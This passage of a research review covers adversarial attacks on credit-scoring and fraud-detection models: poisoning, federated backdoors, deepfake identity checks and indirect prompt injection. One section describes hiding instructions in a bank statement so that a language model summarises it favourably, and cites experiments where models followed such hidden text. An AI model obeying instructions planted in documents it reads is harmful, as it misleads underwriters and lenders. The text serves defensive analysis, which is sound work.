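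The new attack needed no more than ten iterations, but an iteration can take more than one query. The attack first has to find a point where the decision changes and then adjust the fields one by one, which can take as many queries as the number of fields times the number of adjustments to each. For the 15 fields in the dataset that Kazoom and colleagues cite, ten adjustments each would take up to 150 queries for the adjustments alone. The attack also uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, to choose which fields to change. Calculating SHAP values normally requires many of the model's outputs, usually its probabilities. An attacker who received only approvals and refusals would have to estimate the SHAP values from a substitute model.

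The success rate of random changes of the same size also matters. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares deliberate attacks with random noise on models that detect malicious network traffic. On one dataset, a deliberate attack fooled XGBoost in 64.7% of cases, and noise of the same size fooled it in 26.1%. Against another model, TabICL, noise worked almost as well as the attack when larger changes were allowed. That model is fragile enough that bad data could harm it almost as much as an attacker could. The credit studies would be easier to interpret if they all reported how often random noise of the same size succeeded.

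### What an outsider can change, and how often

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, of which 44 considered to some extent whether the altered records were feasible. Only 13 covered all three of fixed fields, valid values and links between fields, and only 11 considered whether a record would look plausible to an expert.

A loan applicant controls the stated income, the purpose of the loan and other answers on the form. Records of debts and missed payments come from the credit bureau, and the applicant can change them only by repaying a debt, moving it or waiting. Niewzwaag and colleagues let applicants alter four numbers, but two of them, the revolving balance and the share of the limit in use, would normally come from a bureau as well. If the lender also asks for payslips or reads income from a bank account, the applicant has to forge evidence to support a false income. In strategic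 classification terms, these checks raise the cost c without changing the model.

A thief with a stolen card can choose the merchant, amount and time of a purchase, but can't change the cardholder's past transactions. This makes features such as total spending in the last 24 hours hard to manipulate. The thief can lower that total only by waiting, and investigators may block the card in the meantime. Many lenders and processors also calculate features that outsiders don't know about. Simonetto and colleagues point out that an applicant who changes one field can't know how the change affects these features.

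Repeated attempts also leave traces. A full loan application usually leaves a record at the credit bureau that other lenders can see, and several in a short time make an applicant look desperate for money. Eligibility checks on comparison websites leave no record that other lenders can see, so a lender that offers them has reason to watch for the same person returning and stating a different income. Fraudsters can make their attempts harder to connect by spreading them over many stolen cards.

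How much a query reveals about a model also depends on the form of the answer. A logistic regression with 20 inputs has 21 unknown numbers, and 21 well-chosen queries would reveal them all if the model returned exact probabilities. A yes or no reveals far less, but US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal.

Public datasets leave out most of these obstacles, including payslips, analysts and records of who applied twice. The LendingClub data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used include the loan's grade and interest rate, which LendingClub had set from its own assessment of the borrower. The attacks changed the income but kept the grade and rate fixed. A borrower who had lied about income might have received a better grade, so in this respect the test may understate the danger.

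Studies inside a bank are rare. Ghamizi and colleagues worked with a bank for *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). Simonetto and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that staff who check applications by hand could stop some attacks. It is the only one of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues single out for measuring an attack's success by the money the bank would lose. The usual success rate gives a flipped decision on a €500 loan the same weight as one on a €50,000 loan.

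## Attacks through training data, identity checks and language models

Besides finding inputs that fool a fixed model, an attacker can target the data that will train the next model, the identity check that comes before the score, or any language model that reads an applicant's documents. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, sort attacks on financial AI into 17 types by the stage at which the attacker acts and the method used.

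| Stage | Types | What the attacker does | Known use against financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–3 | Corrupts labels, inputs or whole records in the training data | Experiments only |
| Training | 4–6 | Corrupts a model that several firms train together, through whole updates, a few parameters or a hidden trigger | Experiments only |
| Inference | 7–10 | Alters a case by direct edits, one gradient step, repeated optimisation or a substitute model | People do misstate inputs, but the mathematical methods come from experiments |
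| Operation | 11–14 | Gives a language model false instructions through odd characters, chosen words, full sentences or outside content | Experiments only, though such instructions exist on ordinary websites |
| Operation | 15–17 | Invents a face, swaps one face for another, or designs fake media to defeat detectors | Suspected cases of fake faces and documents; experiments only for media designed to defeat detectors |

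Zeng and colleagues give their highest risk rating to poisoned records, hidden triggers, instructions in outside content, and face swaps. The ratings reflect what an attack could do, not how often it happens. Only fake identity evidence has a substantial public record of use against financial firms.

There seems to be no public record of anyone poisoning a live credit or fraud model. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* cites a finding that companies working with machine learning feared poisoning more than any other attack, but its examples are from outside finance, such as a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive tweets in 2016. Banks might not disclose a poisoning attack, or might mistake one for ordinary drift.

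### How accepted fraud becomes training data

A thief can poison a fraud model without breaking into the bank's database, because unreported fraud enters the training data labelled as genuine payments.

A simple rule shows how this can escalate. Suppose a bank blocks any transfer more than three standard deviations above the customer's average. A customer has made ten transfers of €150 and ten of €250, so the average is €200, the standard deviation is €50 and the limit is €350. A thief with access to the account sends five transfers of €340. If nobody reports them, the limit rises to €443. Five more transfers of €440 raise it to €571.

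In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack on six fraud detectors. They used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, dated October 2014 to February 2015. About 1% were fraudulent, and most of these frauds were artificial. In each simulation, a thief could watch the accounts of 30 customers and make payments from them for two months. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks.

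The thief had a substitute model and sent only payments that this model accepted. If the bank's detector also accepted a payment, that payment entered the training data as genuine, and the thief tried larger sums after the next retraining. If the detector caught a fraud, the bank protected that customer from then on.

When the bank retrained its detector every two weeks, a thief who knew nothing about it stole between €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and how quickly the thief raised the amounts. The detectors eventually protected between 54% and 91% of the victims, but often only after some frauds had gone through. A thief with a perfect copy of the detector could test every payment in advance. The bank never caught this thief, who took more than €1 million in one setting.

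It is less clear how much of the stolen money was due to poisoning. In the simulations without a perfect copy, the reported rates imply that only about 55 to 114 frauds entered the data, at most 0.024% of all transfers. Retraining weekly generally gave similar results to retraining every two weeks, although it nearly doubled the losses when a thief with full knowledge attacked the neural network. No experiment kept a detector unchanged for comparison.

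Fraudulent payments that the bank accepts also enter the customer's payment history, which the bank uses to calculate features such as the amount sent to an account in the past 30 days. A later fraud can then look more normal even if the bank hasn't retrained its model. This may explain part of the growth in theft.

Two assumptions in the simulation make theft easier than it would be in practice. The substitute model learned from more than half a million earlier transfers at the same bank, data that Paladini and colleagues acknowledge real attackers would find hard to get. The simulation also assumes that no victim complains, even when the average loss is over €10,000. On the other hand, the detectors flagged between 4% and 9% of honest payments, which is more than a real bank could investigate, and a higher cut-off would let more fraud through.

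### Training the detector on imitation attacks

Paladini and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training. Before each retraining, the bank picks genuine payments at random. It keeps the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and changes details that are harder to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. If the current detector accepts an altered payment, the bank labels it as fraud and uses it in training.

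The table gives the average amount stolen across three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The support vector machine (SVM) used here separates fraudulent from genuine payments with a straight boundary. The combined detector joins a random forest to a neural network that looks for unusual payments.

| Detector | Thief with no knowledge, no defence | Same thief, with defence | Thief with full knowledge, no defence | Same thief, with defence |
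|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| SVM | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

The defence almost eliminated theft from the bank that used XGBoost when the thief knew nothing about the detector. It did little for the bank that used the combined detector, and in one setting the thief stole 32% more with the defence than without it. The defence worked mainly by catching the first fraud against each customer, and it was less effective once a fraud had gone through. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

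The bank also needs clean training data at the start and a rough idea of how the thief will behave. A thief might be harder to catch if they copied the customer's details that the bank changes in its artificial frauds, for example by taking over the customer's own connection.

Another common defence is to remove unusual records before training. This did not consistently help here, because the thief designed the payments to look like the customer's own. Against a thief who knew nothing about the detector, the effect of these filters ranged from a 19% reduction in the amount stolen to a 46% increase.

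A bank can also wait to train on accepted payments until customers have had time to report fraud, but the model then takes longer to learn about new kinds of fraud.

Poisoning a credit model this way would take much longer. The attacker would have to take out loans, repay them for at least a year so that the lender records them as good, and then wait for the lender to build a new model. Few criminals are likely to do all that just to change a model. Even for fraud models, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists obstacles that an attacker on an image classifier doesn't face, including a limited budget, features that depend on time, and labels that are confirmed late.

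### Later poisoning experiments

Some later experiments let the attacker edit the training data directly. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kure and colleagues in which changing 5% of the labels in insurance data cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. The attack swapped labels between fraudulent and genuine claims, so 5% may understate the damage to the fraud data. If 6% of claims were fraudulent, changing 5% of all labels by pairing each fraud with a genuine claim and swapping their labels would mark 42% of the frauds as genuine.

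To do this, an attacker would need access to the database or to the people who label the claims. A firm can restrict that access and compare the labels with investigators' original findings. But the comparison would fail if an investigator deliberately recorded the wrong finding.

Poisoning can also build up unnoticed. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, on artificial data with two inputs, in which the attacker added a few bad records before each round of training. The error rate was 0.73% after ten rounds, which would have given a firm little reason to worry, but 30% after 15.

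When firms train a model together, one of them could sabotage it. In federated learning, each firm keeps its customers' records and shares only calculations from them, such as proposed changes to the model's parameters. This protects customers' privacy but prevents the other firms from checking the data. A dishonest participant could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a record contains a certain pattern. According to Zeng and colleagues, one such attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on data from LendingClub and a second lender, while the model's AUROC stayed the same, so a test on ordinary loans would have missed it.

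When the participants hold the same fields for different customers, the central server can discard updates that look very different from the rest. Attackers can respond by making their updates statistically similar to those from honest participants. Zeng and colleagues recommend combining several checks and searching directly for hidden triggers. Most of the attacks they describe in this area used image data, so the attacks' success rates may not carry over to banks.

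### When the record describes someone else

A model that has learned the right link between inputs and default will still give a misleading PD if the inputs are false. Forged payslips can make a real applicant look richer. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often assembled from real and made-up details, and may have its own credit history. The PD may be accurate for the person described in the record, but someone else will take the money.

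Suppose a lender approves 10,000 applicants with a 2% probability of default, and 100 of them are synthetic identities whose creators never intend to repay. Of the 9,900 real borrowers, 198 default. The 100 synthetic identities also default, which brings the total to 298, or about 3%. If the lender records them all as ordinary defaults, its next model will overestimate the risk of honest applicants with similar records by about half.

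To avoid this, the lender has to identify the 100 cases as fraud and label them separately. That is difficult if the borrower is entirely invented, since there is no victim to complain.

Getting income data directly from a bank, employer or tax authority helps against forged payslips, but not against a criminal who applies with a real person's stolen details, because those records are genuine. The lender must also verify that the applicant is the person in the records.

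### Deepfakes in remote identity checks

Many firms check identity remotely by comparing a selfie or short video with the photograph on an identity document. A liveness check, such as a request to blink or turn the head, is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Criminals can try to pass these checks with a deepfake, media generated or altered by AI to imitate a person. They may also use software that feeds a prepared video into the app in place of live camera footage.

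In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit published an alert about deepfake fraud (FinCEN, 2024). Reg Report's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024) describes an increase since 2023 in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes, especially false identity documents. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), criminals used generative AI to open accounts for moving money and committing fraud. The alert relies on suspicious activity reports, which leave out deepfakes that banks fail to notice, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed.

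In one documented case, attackers used a virtual camera to show generated video to a facial recognition service, gained access to a victim's tax account, and sent false invoices. PromptRiskDB reproduces the record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Deepfake results in the theft of $77 million* places the case in Shanghai in 2020 and attributes it to two people. The attack did not involve a credit model, but lenders that verify customers by video depend on the same kind of check.

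Other entries in the catalogue are weaker evidence of successful fraud. PromptRiskDB lists the deepfake tool ProKYC as an "incident" because researchers found it on sale to criminals, but this doesn't show that anyone used it successfully against a lender. In another case, staff at iProov, which sells identity checks, got past liveness checks with face-swap and virtual camera software, but they did so in a test environment (SecurityBrief US, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, 2025).

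Most face-swap tools had serious limits in 2024–25. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 of them and found that five could swap faces in real time, but only three of those could also feed the result into a live identity check. Six of the 17 reproduced subtle facial expressions well, and many failed when the lighting changed or when they had to respond quickly to a prompt. The review relied on the tools' own documentation and websites, not on tests. It covered tools collected up to April 2025, so newer ones may be better.

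FinTech Global's *FinCEN issues alert on deepfake fraud schemes targeting financial institutions* (2024) reports that FinCEN recommends multifactor authentication and live verification. Multifactor authentication makes it harder to take over an existing account, but it does much less at account opening, because a criminal who opens an account in a false name can also register a phone for it.

Live verification helps only if the system also checks where the video comes from. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment that found commercial liveness services often checked whether the person made the right movement but not whether the video was authentic. A lender can look for signs of virtual cameras and altered devices.

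It can also choose a supplier tested against CEN 18099, a European standard for resistance to injected video. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that iProov, which has a commercial interest in stricter checks, recommends this. Because a test can cover only the methods known at the time, the World Economic Forum also recommends combining identity signals from different channels, for example to notice when many applications share a device. Criminals can rotate devices and connections to make these links harder to find.

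### Instructions hidden in documents

None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI in their scoring. An underwriter or fraud analyst at such a bank might still ask a language model to summarise a long file that includes text the applicant wrote.

A language model receives its task and the document as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate the user's instructions from instructions inside the document. An applicant could therefore hide an instruction in a bank statement, perhaps in white letters on a white page, to summarise it favourably. This is called indirect prompt injection. The underwriter would see an ordinary statement and might read in the summary that the applicant's income is stable when it isn't. The lender could then approve the loan because of the summary, even if the credit model worked perfectly.

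No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often this works on loan or underwriting files. The finance experiments that Zeng and colleagues describe concern other tasks. In a 2025 experiment, hidden instructions made AI agents leak personal data during simulated banking tasks. In a 2026 one, hidden text and lookalike letters in news headlines misled automated trading systems.

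Academic peer review is a closer comparison, since authors also want a favourable judgement of a document they wrote. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an experiment in which hidden instructions in submitted papers led language models to inflate their ratings. The effect depends on the model. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) added hidden and visible instructions to PDF files containing simple questions. GPT-4o followed them consistently, while in some of the other tests hidden text had no visible effect. The experiment used very few questions and models that are no longer current.

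Hidden instructions for language models exist outside laboratories. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and a few templates accounted for most of the total. The count doesn't show how many would have worked, and an ordinary website owner has less to gain from planting such instructions than a loan applicant does.

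Lenders can screen documents before a language model reads them. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that looks for instructions hidden from human readers, and reports a very low false alarm rate. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting applications to a standard text format and scoring them for signs of injection, but claims only that this reduces the opportunities for attack. Zeng and colleagues report that one method of disguising characters evaded detectors every time on two datasets. A search for hidden text would also miss an instruction in plain view deep in a long file that nobody reads in full.

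A lender can limit the damage by letting the language model copy figures from a document but not approve loans, and by checking those figures against bank or credit bureau records. Some information, such as an applicant's explanation for a missed payment, has no outside record to check against. The underwriter would have to read that part of the original document, so the summary would save less time.

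## Whether economic stress and attacks make each other worse

Researchers who study economic shocks mostly assume that applicants tell the truth, while those who study attacks mostly assume that the economy stays the same. In a recession, a lender may face falling incomes and false applications together. If stress makes each false application more likely to succeed, or leads more people to submit one, a lender that tests for the two problems separately will underestimate its losses. The argument that this can happen is sound, but the only experiment said to measure the effect has serious flaws. In the historical cases, manipulation grew where lenders had little reason to check for it, in a boom as well as in a slump.

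### More applicants near the cut-off

A false statement changes a decision only if the applicant is close enough to the cut-off. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a predicted PD of up to 5%, and a particular lie lowers the predicted PD by one percentage point. The lie works for applicants whose predicted PD would be between 5% and 6% if they told the truth. If they make up 4% of applicants in a normal year and all of them lie, the lender wrongly approves 400 of every 10,000 applicants. If a downturn raises their share to 7%, it wrongly approves 700, an increase of 75% with the same model and the same lie.

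Each wrong approval can also cost more in a downturn. At a predicted probability of default (PD) of 5.5%, 22 of the 400 people default. If the odds of default have doubled at every score, the true PD is 10.4% and about 73 of the 700 people default.

The effect reverses once stress has pushed most applicants too far past the cut-off for the lie to help. To see where this happens, suppose applicants' log-odds of default are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off is again 5%, and the lie lowers the log-odds by 0.50, which takes an applicant from a PD of 8% to 5%.

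| Median PD of applicants | Refused if honest | Refused, but able to get approved by lying | Share of refused applicants for whom the lie works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 10% | 57% |
| 6% | 58% | 20% | 34% |
| 12% | 83% | 16% | 19% |
| 20% | 94% | 9% | 9% |

The number of flips peaks when the median applicant is slightly above the cut-off. A lender whose typical applicant is safely below it should therefore expect more flips in a downturn, while one that already refuses most applicants may get fewer. The share of refused cases that the attack flips, shown in the last column, falls throughout. Researchers usually report this share as the attack's success rate, so a model could appear more robust in a downturn even though the lender wrongly approves twice as many people.

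Stress moves applicants towards the cut-off only if it changes the model's inputs. If the odds of default double but the application forms look the same as before, a fixed model gives the same PDs. The lender can still cause crowding by lowering its cut-off in response to the higher default rate. In the earlier example, it lowered the cut-off from 5% to 2.6%. With a median PD of 2%, this would leave 17% of applicants close enough to the cut-off for the lie to get them approved, up from 10%, because more applicants have PDs just above the new cut-off than just above the old one. A lender that tightens its cut-off therefore has more reason to verify incomes too.

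### An experiment with calm and volatile periods

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, reports that attacks do almost twice as much damage under stress. Baviskar sorted LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate. The 166,027 loans from times when the VIX was below 15 counted as calm, and the 100,976 from times when it was above 20 counted as stress. The study left out the loans in between.

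Baviskar trained a separate gradient-boosting model for each group, using the same settings. A ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 then altered 2,000 test loans per group.

| Measure | Calm, no attack | Calm, attacked | Stress, no attack | Stress, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0000 | 0.9554 | 1.0000 | 0.9123 |
| Loans classified correctly | 99.85% | 59.40% | 99.70% | 61.55% |
| Defaulters missed at the "balanced" cut-off | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
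| Expected loss per loan | $157 | $491 | $162 | $482 |

AUROC fell by 0.0446 in the calm group and by 0.0877 in the stress group, 1.97 times as much. The rise in missed defaulters was 2.93 times as large under stress. Baviskar suggests that the effects may be larger because stress pushes scores towards the cut-off, as in the argument above, but did not measure how many scores were near it.

The attack also changed the explanations of the model's predictions more in the stress group than in the calm group. Baviskar's index, which averages two statistical measures of similarity and a language model's rating, was 0.90 for the calm group and 0.68 for the stress group. Baviskar hopes that such changes could give early warning of an attack, but one value per group can't show whether explanations change before predictions fail.

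### Problems with the experiment

An AUROC of 1.0000 means that the model ranked virtually every defaulter above every payer. That is almost impossible without information from after the loan was made. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) found that a decision tree reached only 0.689 on LendingClub data when the total amount repaid was excluded. With that field included, accuracy could be well above 90%. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) lists other fields that reveal the outcome, including recoveries and the date of the last payment.

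Baviskar attributes the perfect score to the "high separability of the sampled features" and does not list the inputs. By far the most likely explanation is that the data leaked the outcome, but without the list this is an inference. If it is correct, the attack partly altered records of events that happened after the borrower applied, which no applicant could do.

The near-perfect predictions also make crowding an unlikely explanation, at least around a PD of 50%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0013 for the calm loans and 0.0023 for the stress loans. Any loan with a predicted PD between 40% and 60% has a squared difference of at least 0.16, so at most 0.8% of the calm loans and 1.4% of the stress loans can have been in that range.

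Baviskar's study also does not cover a recession. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) reports that unemployment rates in the counties of Americans who took out mortgages to buy homes fell over the next two years, by an average of 19% for 2014 borrowers and 16% for 2015 borrowers. LendingClub loans run for three or five years, so someone who borrowed during a few volatile weeks in the stock market experienced much the same economy as someone who borrowed just before. The default rates in Baviskar's two groups are also close, at 17.4% and 18.2%.

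Each group had its own model, so the ratio compares two models as well as two periods. A lender in a downturn would normally use a single model trained on earlier data. The gap in AUROC looks too large to come from the choice of test loans alone, but two models that perform equally well when not attacked can still differ in how easily an attack fools them. Baviskar says the pattern held over multiple runs but doesn't report how much the results varied between them.

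Because decision trees have no useful gradient, Baviskar estimated one by raising each input by 0.0001 and checking whether the prediction changed. If an input runs from 0 to 1 and the model has 100 evenly spaced splits on it, only about 1% of values are just far enough below a split for that increase to cross it. PGD leaves the input unchanged for the other 99%. The two models have their splits in different places, so the ratio may mostly reflect how many loans happened to have values just below a split. This last point is an inference.

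By two of the study's measures, the attack did more damage in the calm group. Accuracy fell by 40.5 percentage points there versus 38.2 in the stress group, and expected loss rose by $334 versus $320. The ratio of 2.93 for missed defaulters is based on small numbers, about five additional misses in the calm group and 15 in the stress group. At the other two cut-offs, the increases in missed defaulters were nearly equal in both groups.

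The description of those cut-offs also contains a mistake. One of them is described as flagging the riskiest 10% of loans. Since 17.4% of the calm loans defaulted, it would miss at least 42% of defaulters, but the study reports that it missed 2.9% before the attack. The results without an attack would make more sense if the cut-offs were predicted PDs of 50%, 90% and 95%, though this too is an inference.

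The expected losses come from the model's predictions, as they probably did in Baviskar's other study, so they tripled only because the attack made the model rate the average loan as much riskier. In the calm group, the attacked model misclassified 40.6% of loans, but only 17.4% of loans defaulted, so at least 23% were good loans that it marked as defaults. Here too, the attack mostly did the opposite of what a real applicant would try to do. A lender cannot reliably use the ratio of 1.97 to estimate its own exposure in a recession.

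### A better test

A convincing test would need data without leaks. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) provides 19 public credit datasets with checks for fields recorded after the outcome. Its method also trains a model only on outcomes a lender would already have known. But the method has no calendar dates, so it can't identify loans made in a recession.

The LendingClub file covers 2007 to 2020, but *The Challenger* (2025) excluded 2018 to 2020 because applications fell sharply and default rates became unstable. Those excluded years would be more useful than 2014 and 2015 for testing whether economic stress and attacks make each other worse, although payment relief in 2020 would distort the labels. Mortgage records would be better still. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, 3.5% of people who bought a home with a mortgage in 2004 defaulted within two years, compared with 11.8%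 of those who bought in 2007.

Researchers could train one model on mortgages from 2004, whose two-year outcomes were known by the end of 2006. They could then apply it unchanged to loans from 2008 in counties where unemployment had jumped and counties where it had hardly moved, which would give many comparisons instead of one. Since the records contain only loans that lenders approved, the researchers would set a stricter hypothetical cut-off that refused, say, the riskiest fifth, so that they would know how the "refused" loans turned out.

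The attack should change only what a borrower could falsify, such as stated income, and only to make the borrower look safer. It should keep linked fields consistent and use a search method that works on tree-based models. The researchers should compare it with random changes of the same size. For each group of counties, they would count the flipped decisions and add up the money later lost on them.

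Finally, they could reweight the applicants in the calm counties so that their scores had the same distribution as in the stressed ones. If the two groups then had the same number of flips, crowding near the cut-off would explain the original difference. Because this design gives every applicant the same lie, it would not measure whether more people lie in hard times or tell bigger lies.

### Lenders who sold their loans

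During the US subprime boom, lenders themselves had reason to exploit the models. They increasingly sold their loans to investors, who judged the loans by recorded data such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). A loan officer might also learn that an applicant's job was insecure, but collecting such information took effort and did not raise the price investors paid.

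*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) shows how this affected default models. In 1997, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on subprime loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much of the other information they could collect. The published version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported data, even if other information showed that the borrower was weaker. This may be one cause of the concept drift in subprime loans described earlier.

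The researchers fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. House prices were still rising over most of that period, so they can't explain the error. The table shows how far three versions of the model underestimated the default rate on loans from the last two years of the boom.

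| Year of loan | Fitted only to 1997–2000 | Refitted every year | Refitted, with later house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

For 2006 loans, falling house prices account for 9 of the 15 points of error that remained after annual refitting, and changes in lending may account for much of the rest. Some of the error could come from the two acting together, since rising prices had been hiding the weaker loans. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that this is plausible but did not estimate it. Their study therefore shows that manipulation and an economic shock damaged the same model, but not whether the combined damage was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

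They also checked whether the model would have failed anyway. Its average error was close to zero when they predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales of these loans to investors had grown much. They also considered whether borrowers had temporarily inflated their credit scores. If so, scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially among borrowers with low scores, where the model's errors were largest. Borrowers with high scores were more likely to see a drop.

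Kiefer and Mayock dispute that loan sales are the main reason why default models fail. They also found large errors after 2008, when such sales had almost disappeared. Their model trained on 2006 loans underestimated defaults on 2007 home purchases by 37%. When they gave the model the later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment, it still underestimated them by 12%. A random forest usually did worse than the regression. They argue that the link between a borrower's data and later events, such as a fall in house prices, keeps changing.

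This doesn't rule out that lenders' behaviour made things worse in the subprime market, where the errors were largest for loans with little documentation.

### Incomes that grew only on paper

Borrowers' stated incomes were also unreliable during the boom. Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, compared incomes on mortgage applications with tax records by ZIP code. If home buyers' incomes in a ZIP code grew by 30% on applications between 2002 and 2005, but incomes in tax records grew by 10%, they counted the 20-percentage-point difference as overstatement. Overstatement was highest in ZIP codes with low incomes and low credit scores, where mortgage lending was growing fastest.

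Chicago Booth's *How Fraud Fueled the Housing Boom and Increased Poverty* reports that income growth on mortgage applications and in tax records moved together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005, when they were unrelated for mortgages outside the government-backed system, which typically had looser credit requirements. The gap may have arisen because richer people were buying homes in poor districts, but other measures of mortgage fraud were also high in those districts. Because the evidence is at the district level, it can't show which applicants lied or whether a broker filled in the false figure for them.

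An overstated income may do little visible harm until the economy gets worse. Suppose a borrower claims to take home €3,800 a month but really takes home €3,000, and spends €1,200 on debts and €1,600 on essentials. The borrower has €200 left and can keep paying, so the lender records a good loan. If essentials then rise by €300, the borrower is €100 short each month, although the claimed income would leave a surplus of €700. A model trained on the good years would have learned that people who claim €3,800 are likely to repay.

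False applications may also damage the wider economy. Districts with more income overstatement later had high default rates, weak or negative income growth, and more poverty and unemployment. Mian and Sufi blame lending that grew without matching growth in real incomes. If they are right, manipulated applications helped cause the economic stress, which later exposed the manipulation.

### Fraud in pandemic loans

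The US Paycheck Protection Program is a case of suspected fraud growing during an economic shock. It offered small businesses loans worth $793 billion in 2020 and 2021, which the government would forgive if they met certain conditions. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for four warning signs:

- the business was not registered
- several businesses shared a residential address
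- the implied pay per employee was unusually high
- the number of jobs differed greatly from the number reported to another government programme

*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that about 12% of the loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one sign of possible misreporting. The figure was 23% among fintech lenders, which mostly take applications online. These signs don't prove fraud, and some fraudulent loans will have had none.

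Suspicious lending by fintech firms was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme, even though the worst of the slump was over by then. This suggests that desperation among business owners does not fully explain the increase. Kruger points out that lenders had less incentive to screen applicants because the government bore the losses on bad loans. Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* likewise puts much of the blame on the programme's design, which rewarded speed and gave lenders little reason to check.

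Lenders' practices mattered too. Banking Dive reports that nine of the ten lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were fintech firms. But according to KTVZ, Square and Intuit, which also lent online, had some of the lowest rates. Online lending alone therefore can't explain the difference. These findings concern checks on applications and offer little evidence of how well a credit score resists manipulation.

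### Does hardship cause fraud, or reveal it?

One view is that fraud grows in booms and is discovered in busts. In a boom, lenders compete for customers and relax their checks, and rising asset prices let weak borrowers refinance. The opposite view is that hardship causes fraud, because people who have lost income are more willing to lie. In the game between lender and applicant described earlier, applicants who have lost income have more to gain from an approval, especially if other lenders are refusing them.

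Counts of detected fraud can't show which of these views is right, because lenders often discover a lie only when the loan goes bad. Suppose a lender accepts 100 false applications a year for three years of a boom. Each year, 5% of the outstanding fraudulent loans default, and the lender then discovers the fraud. In the third year it discovers about 14 cases. In the recession that follows, it accepts only 50 false applications, but 25% of the outstanding fraudulent loans default. It discovers about 80 cases that year, more than five times as many as the year before, even though new fraud has halved.

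To avoid this error, researchers have to count false applications by application date. Mian and Sufi's measure does this, and it shows that incomes were overstated during the boom. *Liar's Loan* describes the same sequence at one of the ten largest US mortgage lenders of 2006. Most of the lender's loans required little or no documentation, and it later suffered some of the largest losses in the industry. The first view therefore has much better support for US mortgages in those years.

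The pandemic loans don't clearly support the second view. The suspicious applications arrived during a shock, but hardship, easily available money and weak checks occurred at the same time, and the later rise in suspicious lending fits weak checks better than hardship. None of these studies measured whether people who lose income become more likely to lie. Some probably do, but the size of the effect is unknown.

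In an ordinary recession, unlike in the pandemic programme, lenders bear their own losses and usually tighten their checks. This makes lying harder, but approval also becomes more valuable, so the number of false applications could rise or fall.

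## Detecting that a model has drifted

Because labels arrive late, a firm at first has to judge its model mostly by the inputs and scores. Comparing new inputs and scores with old ones can immediately reveal that the mix of cases has changed, but not whether cases with the same inputs now carry a different risk, which is often what the firm most needs to know.

### The population stability index

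The usual tool for this comparison is the population stability index (PSI). The firm divides its baseline scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band then (e) and now (a):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

A band adds to the total whether its share rises or falls, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The total equals the sum of the KL divergences between the two distributions, one in each direction. The calculation below uses five bands that each held 20% of applicants at the start.

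| Band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
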